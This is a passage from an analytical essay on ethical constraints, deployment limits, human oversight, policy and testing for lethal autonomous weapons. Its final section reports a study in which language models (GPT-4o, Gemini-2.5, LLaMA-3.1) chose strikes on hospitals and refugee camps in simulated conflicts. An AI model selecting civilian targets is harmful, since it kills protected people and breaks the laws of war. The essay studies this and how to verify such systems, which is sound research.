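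Somebody also has to decide when an operation ends. If the total never resets, the robot will stop fighting after a few deaths, but if it resets every hour, the robot can wait for the reset and attack again. The total also has to cover the whole force. Otherwise, four aircraft that each attack one lorry would each record two deaths instead of the combined eight.

Software can check plans, at least in simple settings. Nallur describes how Louise Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which searches a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, to verify that an autonomous aircraft picks the plan with the fewest ethical violations. He objects that this method assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen. A plan with no violations in the model can still go badly wrong if, for example, the model lists a market as closed on a day when it is open.

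### An argument from undecidability

All these gaps come from something the designers left out. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a machine could fail even if nothing were missing. They start from the trolley problem and remove, one at a time, the usual excuses for a wrong choice. In their final case, exactly one of two actions is right, all the information is available, and events are deterministic. They prove that even then, no computer program can always find the right action.

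In one case, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software that controls a set of railway points, along with its complete source code. A robot has to check the code. It must keep the engineer in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. Otherwise, it must eventually release her.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose some program H could. H could then be used to build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D halts. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so H can't exist.

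For any program B and input y, the engineer can write railway control software that receives a signal of n digits, runs B on y for n steps, and sends the train towards the workers only if B has halted by then. Each run finishes quickly, after about n steps. If B never halts, the software is safe for every possible signal. If B halts after a million steps, the software is safe for signals shorter than a million digits and deadly for all others. A robot that could always tell safe software from deadly software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Englert and colleagues' result thus holds even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly.

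They adapt the case to war. Terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some road convoys to make the convoys crash. Army drones have to inspect each convoy's software and destroy the convoy if and only if its software is malicious. By the same proof, no drone can always classify the software correctly.

The proof is sound, but it concerns programs that can receive inputs of any length and machines with unlimited memory, so it shows less about weapons than it may seem to. A real computer has a finite memory and so a finite number of states. Without new input, it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so another machine could in principle determine which. In practice, a computer with just one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far too many to search. For real machines, the obstacle is the time available, which the proof doesn't measure.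 Englert and colleagues say that time limits make the problem harder, but they leave a rigorous treatment to others. They also concede that the cases in which a program must fail may be rare and artificial.

The result doesn't affect the governor's own checks. To determine whether a target is inside the mission area and near a clinic, the governor evaluates a short formula, and that evaluation always finishes. The difficulty arises only when the right answer depends on what an arbitrary program will do.

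Even then, a drone can avoid killing the innocent by testing possible inputs one after another and attacking only if it finds one that causes a crash. It would never attack a convoy with safe software, and given unlimited time, it would find every malicious one. However, it could never finish checking a safe convoy this way. The engineer would therefore stay in custody for ever, but the convoy could drive on while the drone kept searching. In reality, a malicious convoy might crash before the drone found the fatal input. The drone would then have failed to prevent a disaster, but it would not have made an unethical lethal response in Arkin's sense.

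Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether humans would do better, so their theorem gives no reason to prefer a human inspector. They worry that a government could use it to excuse a war crime by its robots as a "provably" unavoidable exception. That excuse should fail whenever the robot could have held fire. They recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. This is compatible with their theorem, because a manufacturer can choose to write software for which such a proof exists. Even with that proof, the specification might not cover a situation such as a wedding.

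### When holding fire costs lives

The closed-world rule assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. This assumption is easier to accept for a robot than for a soldier because, as *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* points out, a robot doesn't fear for its own life.

But this covers only danger to the robot, and soldiers also have duties to protect other people. Since 1999, the UN Security Council has authorised many peacekeeping missions to use force to protect civilians under imminent threat. If gunmen arrive at a camp in vehicles that the guard robot cannot classify, the closed-world rule prevents the robot from stopping them, and people in the camp may be hurt or killed as a result.

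Suppose a robot faces 100 situations that the constraints do not cover. In some, an attack is under way and the robot could save ten lives by firing. In the rest, there is no threat, and firing would kill two people. These figures are invented.

| Attacks among the 100 | Lives lost if the robot always holds fire | Lives lost if it always fires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 190 |
| 20 | 200 | 160 |

Holding fire leads to fewer deaths than shooting if fewer than about 17 in 100 of these situations are attacks, and to more deaths if the rate is higher. Nobody can know the real rate for situations that nobody foresaw. One can still defend the rule by arguing that killing people is worse than failing to save them, and most armies would be reluctant to let a machine shoot whenever its constraints did not cover a situation. But that is a moral argument about who should bear the risk, and the rule's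 defenders should make it openly instead of calling the null response safe.

When a robot doesn't recognise a situation and refuses to act, human guards patrolling alongside it can step in, so the refusal does little harm. But if the army has replaced the guards with the robot, nobody is left to protect the camp. Commanders should therefore be slow to use a robot as the only protection for people who are likely to come under attack.

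Besides holding fire and reporting the refusal to its planner and operator, a guard robot could sound an alarm, block the gate with its body or call for troops. Designers should plan such responses for situations the robot doesn't understand.

Doing nothing can sometimes kill. A laser-guided bomb steers towards the spot a laser is pointing at. If the governor switches the laser off while the bomb is falling because the scene has become unfamiliar, the bomb continues without guidance and may hit a house. Pilots can instead move the laser to an empty field. A robot would need a similar plan before it released the bomb, including a safe place to send it.

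### Enemies who know the rules

An enemy who learns when a robot holds fire can arrange to be in that situation. Some ways to do this are lawful. Sparrow points out that if a robot attacks only people who are firing, troops may stop shooting while it is overhead and start again when it leaves. That is no more treacherous than hiding. The robot would still be useful, because it could stop the enemy from firing just by flying past, but it couldn't stop troops from digging in or moving to a better position.

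Fighters could raise their hands in fake surrender whenever a robotic aircraft approached, then pick up their rifles once it had gone. This is unlawful but may work every time, and Sparrow notes that they might escape punishment unless the robot recorded or transmitted what it saw. The robot could remember their faces, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because the same men might really surrender the next day. It could also circle until troops arrived to take them prisoner, but then ten men surrendering in ten different places could keep ten aircraft circling.

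The closed-world rule gives the enemy another way to avoid attack, because they need only look unfamiliar. Fighters could cover their lorries with carnival decorations or carry their rifles inside rolled-up carpets so that the software does not recognise the scene. If the designers respond by making the robot less cautious about unfamiliar scenes, it becomes more dangerous to people at real carnivals.

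When fighters exploit a robot's constraints, civilians suffer much of the harm. If a robot never attacks near clinics, fighters have a reason to move next to one. International law forbids them to use civilians as shields, but the attacker still has to protect those civilians when the enemy breaks this rule. The patients may be safe from the robot but still in danger from the human soldiers the army sends instead.

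Keeping the constraints secret would help only a little, because the treaties are public and an enemy can learn much of the rest by watching what the robots refuse to attack. Englert and colleagues mention Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designers could test C this way by assuming that the enemy has read every constraint. Commanders can also vary the parts that come from their own orders, such as the distance the robot keeps from a medical building, so that fighters can't rely on an exact figure. The parts that come from the law have to stay fixed, because a robot that occasionally shot people with their hands up would be harder to exploit but would commit the killings the constraints are meant to prevent.

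## Limiting where and against what the robot may act

Designers will never foresee every situation, such as a wedding or a lorry full of chlorine, but a commander can keep the robot away from places where it would meet the ones they missed. Let M be the set of situations that a robot may meet on a mission, and V the set in which its constraints give the right verdict. The danger comes from M − V, the situations the robot may meet in which its constraints do not give the right verdict. M − V gets smaller when better constraints enlarge V or when limits on deployment shrink M.

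An order that keeps the robot out of villages, for example, protects wedding guests, mourners and market traders even if nobody thought of them. But it also prevents the robot from helping soldiers there.

Some limits are physical and others depend on software. A gun bolted to a ship's deck can't move into a town, and a drone with fuel for 20 minutes can't search for targets for six hours. But a rule such as "attack only tanks" works only if the robot's software can reliably tell a tank from other vehicles, such as a school bus full of children.

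### What each limit removes

Restricting the robot to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, removes most of the doubt about people's status, because the robot no longer has to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. Israel's Harpy drone, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* traces to the early 1990s, can find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself. Some doubt remains, because a radar may stand beside a clinic and a tank has a crew. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Haines worries that autonomous weapons won't be able to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Even a robot that attacks only vehicles faces that problem when a crew climbs out of a tank. The problem nearly disappears only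 when the targets have nobody inside, as with missiles in flight.

Limiting the area where the robot may act reduces uncertainty about its surroundings. Before the mission, officers can survey a valley of ten square kilometres, mark its two clinics on the map and find out which farmers carry guns. They can also estimate what share of the people there are combatants, which they need to interpret the classifier's certainty. They could hardly do this for a whole province, and even in a small area the survey is reliable only for things that stay where they are.

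Limiting how long the robot may act keeps the survey up to date. If someone surveyed the valley ten minutes before the attack, little will have changed. After six hours, school may have finished, or a road closure elsewhere may have sent buses through the valley.

If there are no civilians in the area, the robot hardly needs its proportionality table, but it still has to recognise enemies who surrender or are wounded. Arkin's mission in a demilitarised zone relies on civilians being absent. This limit removes more uncertainty than any of the others, but it is also the hardest to guarantee. Even if an army orders everyone to leave a district, some people will be too ill to go or will stay to feed their animals, and they keep their legal protection.

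A cap on the number of attacks limits how much harm a mistake can do before someone notices it, though it doesn't make any single attack safer. Suppose the software classes every minibus with a roof rack as a rocket launcher. A robot that may attack 20 times before anyone reviews the results could destroy 20 minibuses, while a robot that must stop for review after each attack would destroy only one. The cap works even if nobody foresaw the mistake. Like a limit on total deaths, it has to cover the whole force.

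People can also take part in decisions to fire during the mission. A robot that needs approval ("human in the loop") proposes a target and fires only if an operator agrees. A supervised robot ("human on the loop") fires by itself unless the operator stops it. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is busy or the enemy has jammed the radio. The robot that needs approval then holds fire but the supervised one attacks, so supervision prevents only the mistakes that somebody notices in time.

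The same machine can often work with or without a human making the decision to attack. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves. In 2023 the American company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. An army could drop that step by changing its procedures, without buying a new drone.

### A ship and a town

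The Phalanx gun and a robot that patrols a town both choose targets by themselves, but the limits on them are very different.

| Limit | Missile defence on a ship | Robot patrolling a town |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Fast objects flying at the ship | People, some of whom are fighters |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | Streets, courtyards and rooms |
| Duration | While the crew expects an attack | Hours or days |
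| Civilians | Few, mostly in airliners and fishing boats | Everywhere |
| Number of attacks | As many as there are incoming missiles, until the ammunition runs out | Possibly dozens |
| Human role | The crew can switch it off but may have only seconds | An operator may have minutes, if the radio works |

The ship's designers can base their constraints on speed, height and course, because hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound. The town robot's designers have no similar measurements for telling a fighter from a civilian. The ship's crew may have less time to intervene than the town robot's operator, but the ship's weapon is still safer because the other limits leave so little for the machine to judge.

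Even when a weapon is meant to fire only at an object, in a small area of open sea and on a human's order, it can still endanger people. In 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach. Both crew members ejected safely.

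Some autonomy can be acceptable even in a town, because the choice of target can matter more than the place. From 2005 the American military used a land version of Phalanx in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, with ammunition that destroys itself in the air to reduce the danger to people below. Civilians were all around the gun, but it did not have to classify any of them.

### When civilians arrive after launch

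Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A limit set at launch reduces this uncertainty, but the scene can change before the robot arrives.

Suppose officers check a valley of ten square kilometres, find no civilians and launch a robot with orders to attack any armoured vehicle there. Groups of civilians enter at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour. If they arrive independently of one another, the probability that at least one group has entered an area A within t hours is

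1 − e^(−r × A × t)

where e is about 2.718. Let r be 0.05 (an invented figure), so that one group enters the valley every two hours on average.

| Time since the check | Probability that civilians have entered |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 3 hours | 78% |
| 6 hours | 95% |

Area and time have the same effect in this formula, so an officer can make up for a larger area with a shorter mission. Halving the area and shortening the mission from one hour to 30 minutes would reduce the figure from 39% to 12%. But the formula assumes that people travel independently, which they rarely do in a war. When shelling starts nearby, hundreds may flee through the area at once, so the assumption that it is empty may be wrong when the fighting is heaviest.

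After six hours, the robot may still be within every limit its commander set: the right valley, the permitted time and the right type of vehicle. But a family may be using the vehicle the robot is about to attack as shelter from the shelling.

The target may change as well. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. The commander approved an attack on a formation, perhaps in open country, and some of the tanks may now be parked between houses. Confining the drones to the original search area would not settle the question, since the houses may be in that area too.

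Under the first Additional Protocol, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching, only the robot's sensors can detect this. The launch conditions should therefore also be constraints in C, so that the governor checks them again before each shot. The robot might hold fire if more than 15 minutes have passed since a person last looked at the area, or if it senses anyone on foot.

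Some of these conditions are easy to recheck. The robot has a clock, and it can usually determine its position unless the enemy jams satellite navigation. Confirming that no civilians are present is much harder, because they may be in cellars or behind walls. A commander who relies on an area being empty should therefore also set a short time limit.

### Human approval as a remedy

An operator who approves each target can use knowledge that the designers left out. He may recognise a wedding from the decorated cars, or question whether a group are fighters because it includes elderly women. The robot's obligation to fire would then come from a person who has seen the scene, rather than from an order written a week earlier. If the operator refused every attack that the constraints wrongly allowed, gaps in the constraints could no longer lead to an unlawful attack. Unlike overriding the governor's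 refusal, requiring approval can only prevent attacks, because the governor must still permit each shot.

All this assumes that the operator examines the scene. Suppose, for illustration, that one operator is responsible for 20 robots and each proposes six attacks an hour. He then has to decide 120 cases an hour, or one every 30 seconds without a break. In that time he can look at the robot's picture, on which the software may already have labelled the man a combatant, but he can't phone anyone in the village.

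A more accurate robot can make the operator less careful. If 98 of every 100 of the robot's proposals are sound, an operator who approves everything is right 98% of the time and gets little practice at spotting the other two. Psychologists call overreliance on a machine's output *automation bias*.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the returning aircraft as an enemy missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A human approved the shot, but the crew relied on the system's classification to identify the target.

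Time can also run short because there are many targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender marked people in Gaza as targets and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one. According to the report, they used that time mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, the officers were under time pressure even though many of these targets were men at home who threatened nobody at that moment.

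These cases show that an "approve" button alone is not enough, but approval may still prevent some bad attacks, since the ones an operator refuses rarely make the news. Approval should work best when the operator has time, a source of information other than the robot, and no reason to fear punishment for refusing. An army could also test whether operators catch mistakes by adding known ones to the list of proposed attacks, with the weapon disconnected. Airports do this with fake images of weapons in luggage scans.

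Armies also have reasons to remove the approval step. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine outlines an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

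An army that expects jamming has to accept some failed missions or rely on limits other than an operator's approval, because a drone that needs approval can't attack when its radio link is blocked. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can operate where the enemy blocks radio control. Just Security adds that it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

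### What the Red Cross and the Pentagon require

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The organisation set out the details in 2021. The United States has its own policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

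| Limit | Red Cross position | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects, such as those that are military by nature | No ban on targeting people |
| Area and duration | Limits on both | The weapon must finish within the time and area its users intend, or else stop or ask the operator |
| Civilians | Restrictions such as use only where none are present | No separate limit beyond the law of war |
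| Number of attacks | Limits on the scale of use | No fixed cap |
| Human role | Supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |

The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out most of the uses Arkin has in mind, including room clearing and operations against snipers. The robot would no longer need to make the hardest perceptual judgments, such as whether someone has surrendered or is taking part in the fighting. But the banned uses aren't always the most uncertain ones, since identifying a soldier in an empty desert may be easier than working out who will die when a tank explodes in a city. The Red Cross also supports the ban for ethical reasons, so a more accurate classifier would not be enough to answer its objections.

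The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, made this point about the 2012 version, and it applies to the 2023 text too. The directive's term "appropriate" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, given how different the ship and the town are, but an outsider can't use the word to show that a particular weapon breaks the policy.

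The review process has more effect. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects are exempt, so a ship's missile defence can skip this review but the town robot can't. An approved weapon needs a new review if its users change the intended targets or surroundings substantially from those the officials approved. This is a sensible safeguard for a robot with bounded morality, because constraints that work in a demilitarised zone may fail in a market. The directive also covers non-lethal force, which Arkin's definition leaves out.

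This text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. No updated version seems to have appeared in public by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster but keep it controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervised weapon could meet that standard without anyone approving its targets.

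### The talks in Geneva

States negotiate on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale in a 2023 report, then began drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a newer draft of 5 June 2026 and a final report. The group's chair later told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September.

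States can agree on a text and still disagree about the limits it sets. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Türkiye stated for the record at the United Nations that it reads the final report's references to control as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control. A state with this reading could accept the text and still field a robot that chooses its own targets for hours.

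Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 by August 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel signalled that they would oppose binding rules. The United States instead proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, WGCU reported.

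The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The expert group has two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The critics have the better case on timing, because armies can field these weapons during the two years without new international limits.

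States that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. That would avoid a veto, but the states most likely to use the robots could refuse to join. The landmine ban still seems to have had some influence on the United States, which never joined but, as WGCU notes, stopped deploying mines over time and reduced its stockpile.

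## Testing whether the definition is met

Before an army uses such a robot, it has to find out how often the robot would attack people it shouldn't, whatever limits states agree on. This means checking whether the software obeys its constraints given the sensor data, and whether the constraints and the robot's interpretation of that data are correct.

In a simulation, the tester decides who each person is and can therefore score every attack twice, once against the robot's description of the scene and once against the facts.

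| Simulated event | Scored against the robot's description | Scored against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The robot classes a farmer as a combatant and fires | Pass | Fail |
| It recognises a surrendering fighter, has no constraint on surrender, and fires | Pass | Fail |
| It classes a fighter as a civilian, and a bug makes it fire anyway | Fail | Pass |
| It classes a fighter correctly, has orders to engage him, and fires | Pass | Pass |

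The bug in the third row is easy to overlook because no protected person is hurt, but the next time it occurs, the target may really be a civilian. A robot with a perfect record in the middle column could still kill any number of farmers.

### Proving that the software obeys

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program, or a model of it, has a certain property for every possible input. In model checking, an engineer describes the states a system can be in, the steps between them, and a property that must always hold. Model-checking software then follows every path and, if one violates the property, prints that path as a counterexample.

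The override that Arkin's group designed makes a good example. Under its exclusive OR, the robot can fire if it has either the governor's permission or an operator's override, but not both. Suppose an engineer asks a model checker to confirm that the robot can't fire while an operator is using the override to stop an attack. It would find this path:

1. The governor permits the attack and there is no override, so the robot can fire.
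2. The operator overrides the governor to stop the attack, so the robot can't fire.
3. An ambulance arrives and the governor withdraws its permission, so the robot can fire.

A tester who pressed the stop button a thousand times in a simulation without ambulances would never see this fault.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used this method to verify that an aircraft picks the least unethical plan. They keep the program that makes decisions separate from the sensors and engines. Because nobody could check every state of the sky around the aircraft, they give the decision program every relevant combination of statements about the world, true or false, and check what it chooses. Fisher and his co-authors acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the information may be wrong.

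Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the arms company Raytheon apply formal proof to whole missions. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a flow chart of goals, such as searching an area. Each goal has three exits: success, final failure, and cases where continuing would break an ethical constraint. The third exit is separate because a robot that finds a clinic in its target area needs a different next step from a robot with a dead engine. The robot that finds the clinic could consult a human commander before using lethal force.

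The mission is stored in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations. Reasoning software can prove that the vehicles have the capabilities the goals require, that no path through the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one path might achieve the goals. Without this last check, a planner could add so many constraints that the mission was safe only because it could not be completed.

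The proof relies on a relation called "canIdentify", which records that a vehicle can recognise an imminent breach of a particular constraint. If a planner enters that the aircraft can identify surrender, the proof succeeds even if the camera has never detected a raised hand. Brutzman and colleagues state this assumption and say that the conditions for an imminent breach must come from outside the model.

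The ontology is written in OWL, a language that treats a missing fact as unknown instead of false, which is the reverse of Arkin's closed-world rule. Suppose the ontology requires every lethal goal to have a constraint, and the planner forgets to enter one. The reasoning software may infer that some unnamed constraint exists and report no error. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring a different language, SHACL, to avoid such problems.

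Any such proof also assumes that the running code matches the model and that the engineer has stated the right property. Nobody can write a formula for what all pictures of surrendering people have in common, so testers can't prove that a classifier recognizes surrender and have to try it on examples instead.

### Choosing the situations

Simulation lets testers repeat a scene thousands of times without endangering anyone, and it can show where a fault lies. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system for drones that can replace image recognition with correct labels from the simulator. If the robot attacks someone it shouldn't even when the labels are correct, the fault is in the constraints or the code. If it does so only with its real recognition software, the fault is in perception. Tests that use only correct labels do not test perception. *Information-Theoretic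 Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), for example, appraises a simulated weapon's choices in two scenarios but assumes that its target recognition can be trusted.

Thirty yes-or-no features produce about a billion situations, more than testers can simulate. *Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by covering combinations of a few features at a time. Eight well-chosen scenes can include all four combinations of yes and no for every pair of the 30 features. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST examined software failures in several fields and found that most involved only one or two factors, and none more than six. The method suits tests of the robot's perception, because dusk and rain might each be harmless but together hide a man's raised hands.

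It works less well for constraints, because one reason to hold fire can hide the absence of another. The robot in the earlier example that recognises surrender but has no constraint on it wrongly fires in only one of its 32 situations. In the other 15 that involve surrender, something else stops it, such as a nearby clinic or the lack of an order. Six scenes can cover every pair of its five features and still miss the situation in which it wrongly fires.

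A better test of the constraints starts with the situation in which the robot should fire and changes one feature at a time. This takes six scenes for five features and 31 for 30. Aviation authorities expect similar coverage, called *modified condition/decision coverage*, for the most safety-critical flight software. The one-feature-at-a-time test finds a missing constraint only if the tester has included the relevant feature.

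### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the robot commits no violations in n trials, and let p be its true rate of violations per trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean run one time in 20:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a robot commits no violations in 3,000 trials, then by the *rule of three* the upper bound on its violation rate is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, at a 95% confidence level. The true rate may be far lower. The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single violation in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

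A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because a fleet that makes 20,000 such decisions could commit 20 violations and stay within the bound. Supporting a bound of one in a million would take three million trials without a violation. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the same arithmetic for driverless cars in 2016. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate per mile is no higher than that of American drivers.

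Simulated trials are cheaper than miles on the road, but 3,000 of them may contain much less evidence than the number suggests.

| What the 3,000 clean trials consist of | Trials that count | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent situations | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The same, but only 60 include someone surrendering | 60, for surrender | About 5%, for surrender |
| 100 near-identical versions of each of 30 villages | 30, if all versions of a village pass or fail together | About 10% |

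A tester could get a low overall error rate by filling the trials with empty roads, where the robot has nobody to shoot. The test report should therefore give a separate bound on the error rate for each kind of case that matters, such as surrenders, ambulances and children near a target.

The bound also holds only for situations like those sampled. Suppose 2% of the situations in a real war are of a kind the trials left out. The tests provide no bound for these, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Another 30,000 trials of the same kind would hardly change that figure. An enemy may also look for situations the testers missed, and random sampling doesn't account for this. Strictly speaking, each software update also restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the update doesn't affect the behaviour they tested.

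### Readiness scores

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a given system is for it. The programme does not develop weapons or the software that controls them. In January 2024, DARPA requested proposals for a "systematic decomposition of ethical autonomy values", methods for measuring those values and a prototype test system. That December, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said that nobody knew whether it was possible.

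Arkin, Wagner and two Lockheed Martin engineers describe one approach in their DARPA-funded paper on reliably ethical weapons. They start with a mission, such as the attack on the convoy near the hospital, and simulate many variants of it. Three things determine the final score.

| Component | What it measures | When testers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical difficulty | How hard the mission is | Before the simulation |
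| Ethical capability | What the weapon's specifications, design and test records support | Before the simulation |
| Ethical activity | What the weapon does in each variant | During the simulation |

The testers use the results in an *assurance graph*. Its top claim, that the weapon acts ethically, is too broad to test directly, so they split it into claims about the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and then into smaller claims, until they can check each one by observation. A critic can easily inspect the argument and point to the exact claim he doubts. But somebody still has to judge whether the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one.

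The weapon gets an "autonomous readiness level" for each principle. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers are percentage improvements on that minimum, and optional letters record conduct beyond what the law requires. Arkin and colleagues don't specify what the percentages measure or how the three components combine. A commander would need to know both before relying on a rating of 3.

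The paper is undated, but the format of its contract number suggests an award in US fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, so the paper can't be much older than DARPA's announcement. It reports no test results, and its assurance graph is captioned as still under development.

REBAR, which appeared in May 2026, is further along. It probably belongs to the same programme, since several of its authors work for Kitware and it also produces readiness levels. Its graph breaks the five principles down into 135 observables, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Diller and colleagues tried it on a simulated quadcopter that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them, but doesn't attack anything.

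Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100. A simulated run counts towards the score only at the highest difficulty level that all its conditions reach, so a system cannot get full credit for one hard condition. For example, spotting a vehicle from 6,000 metres at noon in clear weather earns only 10 points, because the light and weather make it easy.

| | Task of difficulty 30 | Task of difficulty 50 | Task of difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
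|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Failed | Achieved | Achieved | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The score is the lowest difficulty among the tasks the system *achieved*, so failing the easiest task raised it from 30 to 50. The confidence figure fell at the same time, so a commander would need to see both numbers to tell that something went wrong. Even both numbers would not be enough for a weapon, because they don't show whether the system failed to read a number plate or failed to notice a child.

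"Ethical difficulty" is also a questionable name for what these examples measure, which is fog, rain, light and altitude. Fog makes a tank hard to see, but a clearly visible boy with a rifle may be a much harder case ethically.

### Language models that choose targets

Armies are also considering using large language models to plan attacks, and researchers have begun to test which targets the models choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated air conflicts with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns, and each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five of them on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

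| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target | Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

The average simulated death toll from a strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Six countries could take 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA chose civilian targets in only about 1.4% of them, but one deliberate strike on a hospital is a serious crime. Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models are also old now. Even so, they had no difficult perceptual task, since the menu explicitly described the target as a refugee camp. A simple governor with a rule against civilian targets would have blocked all these strikes.

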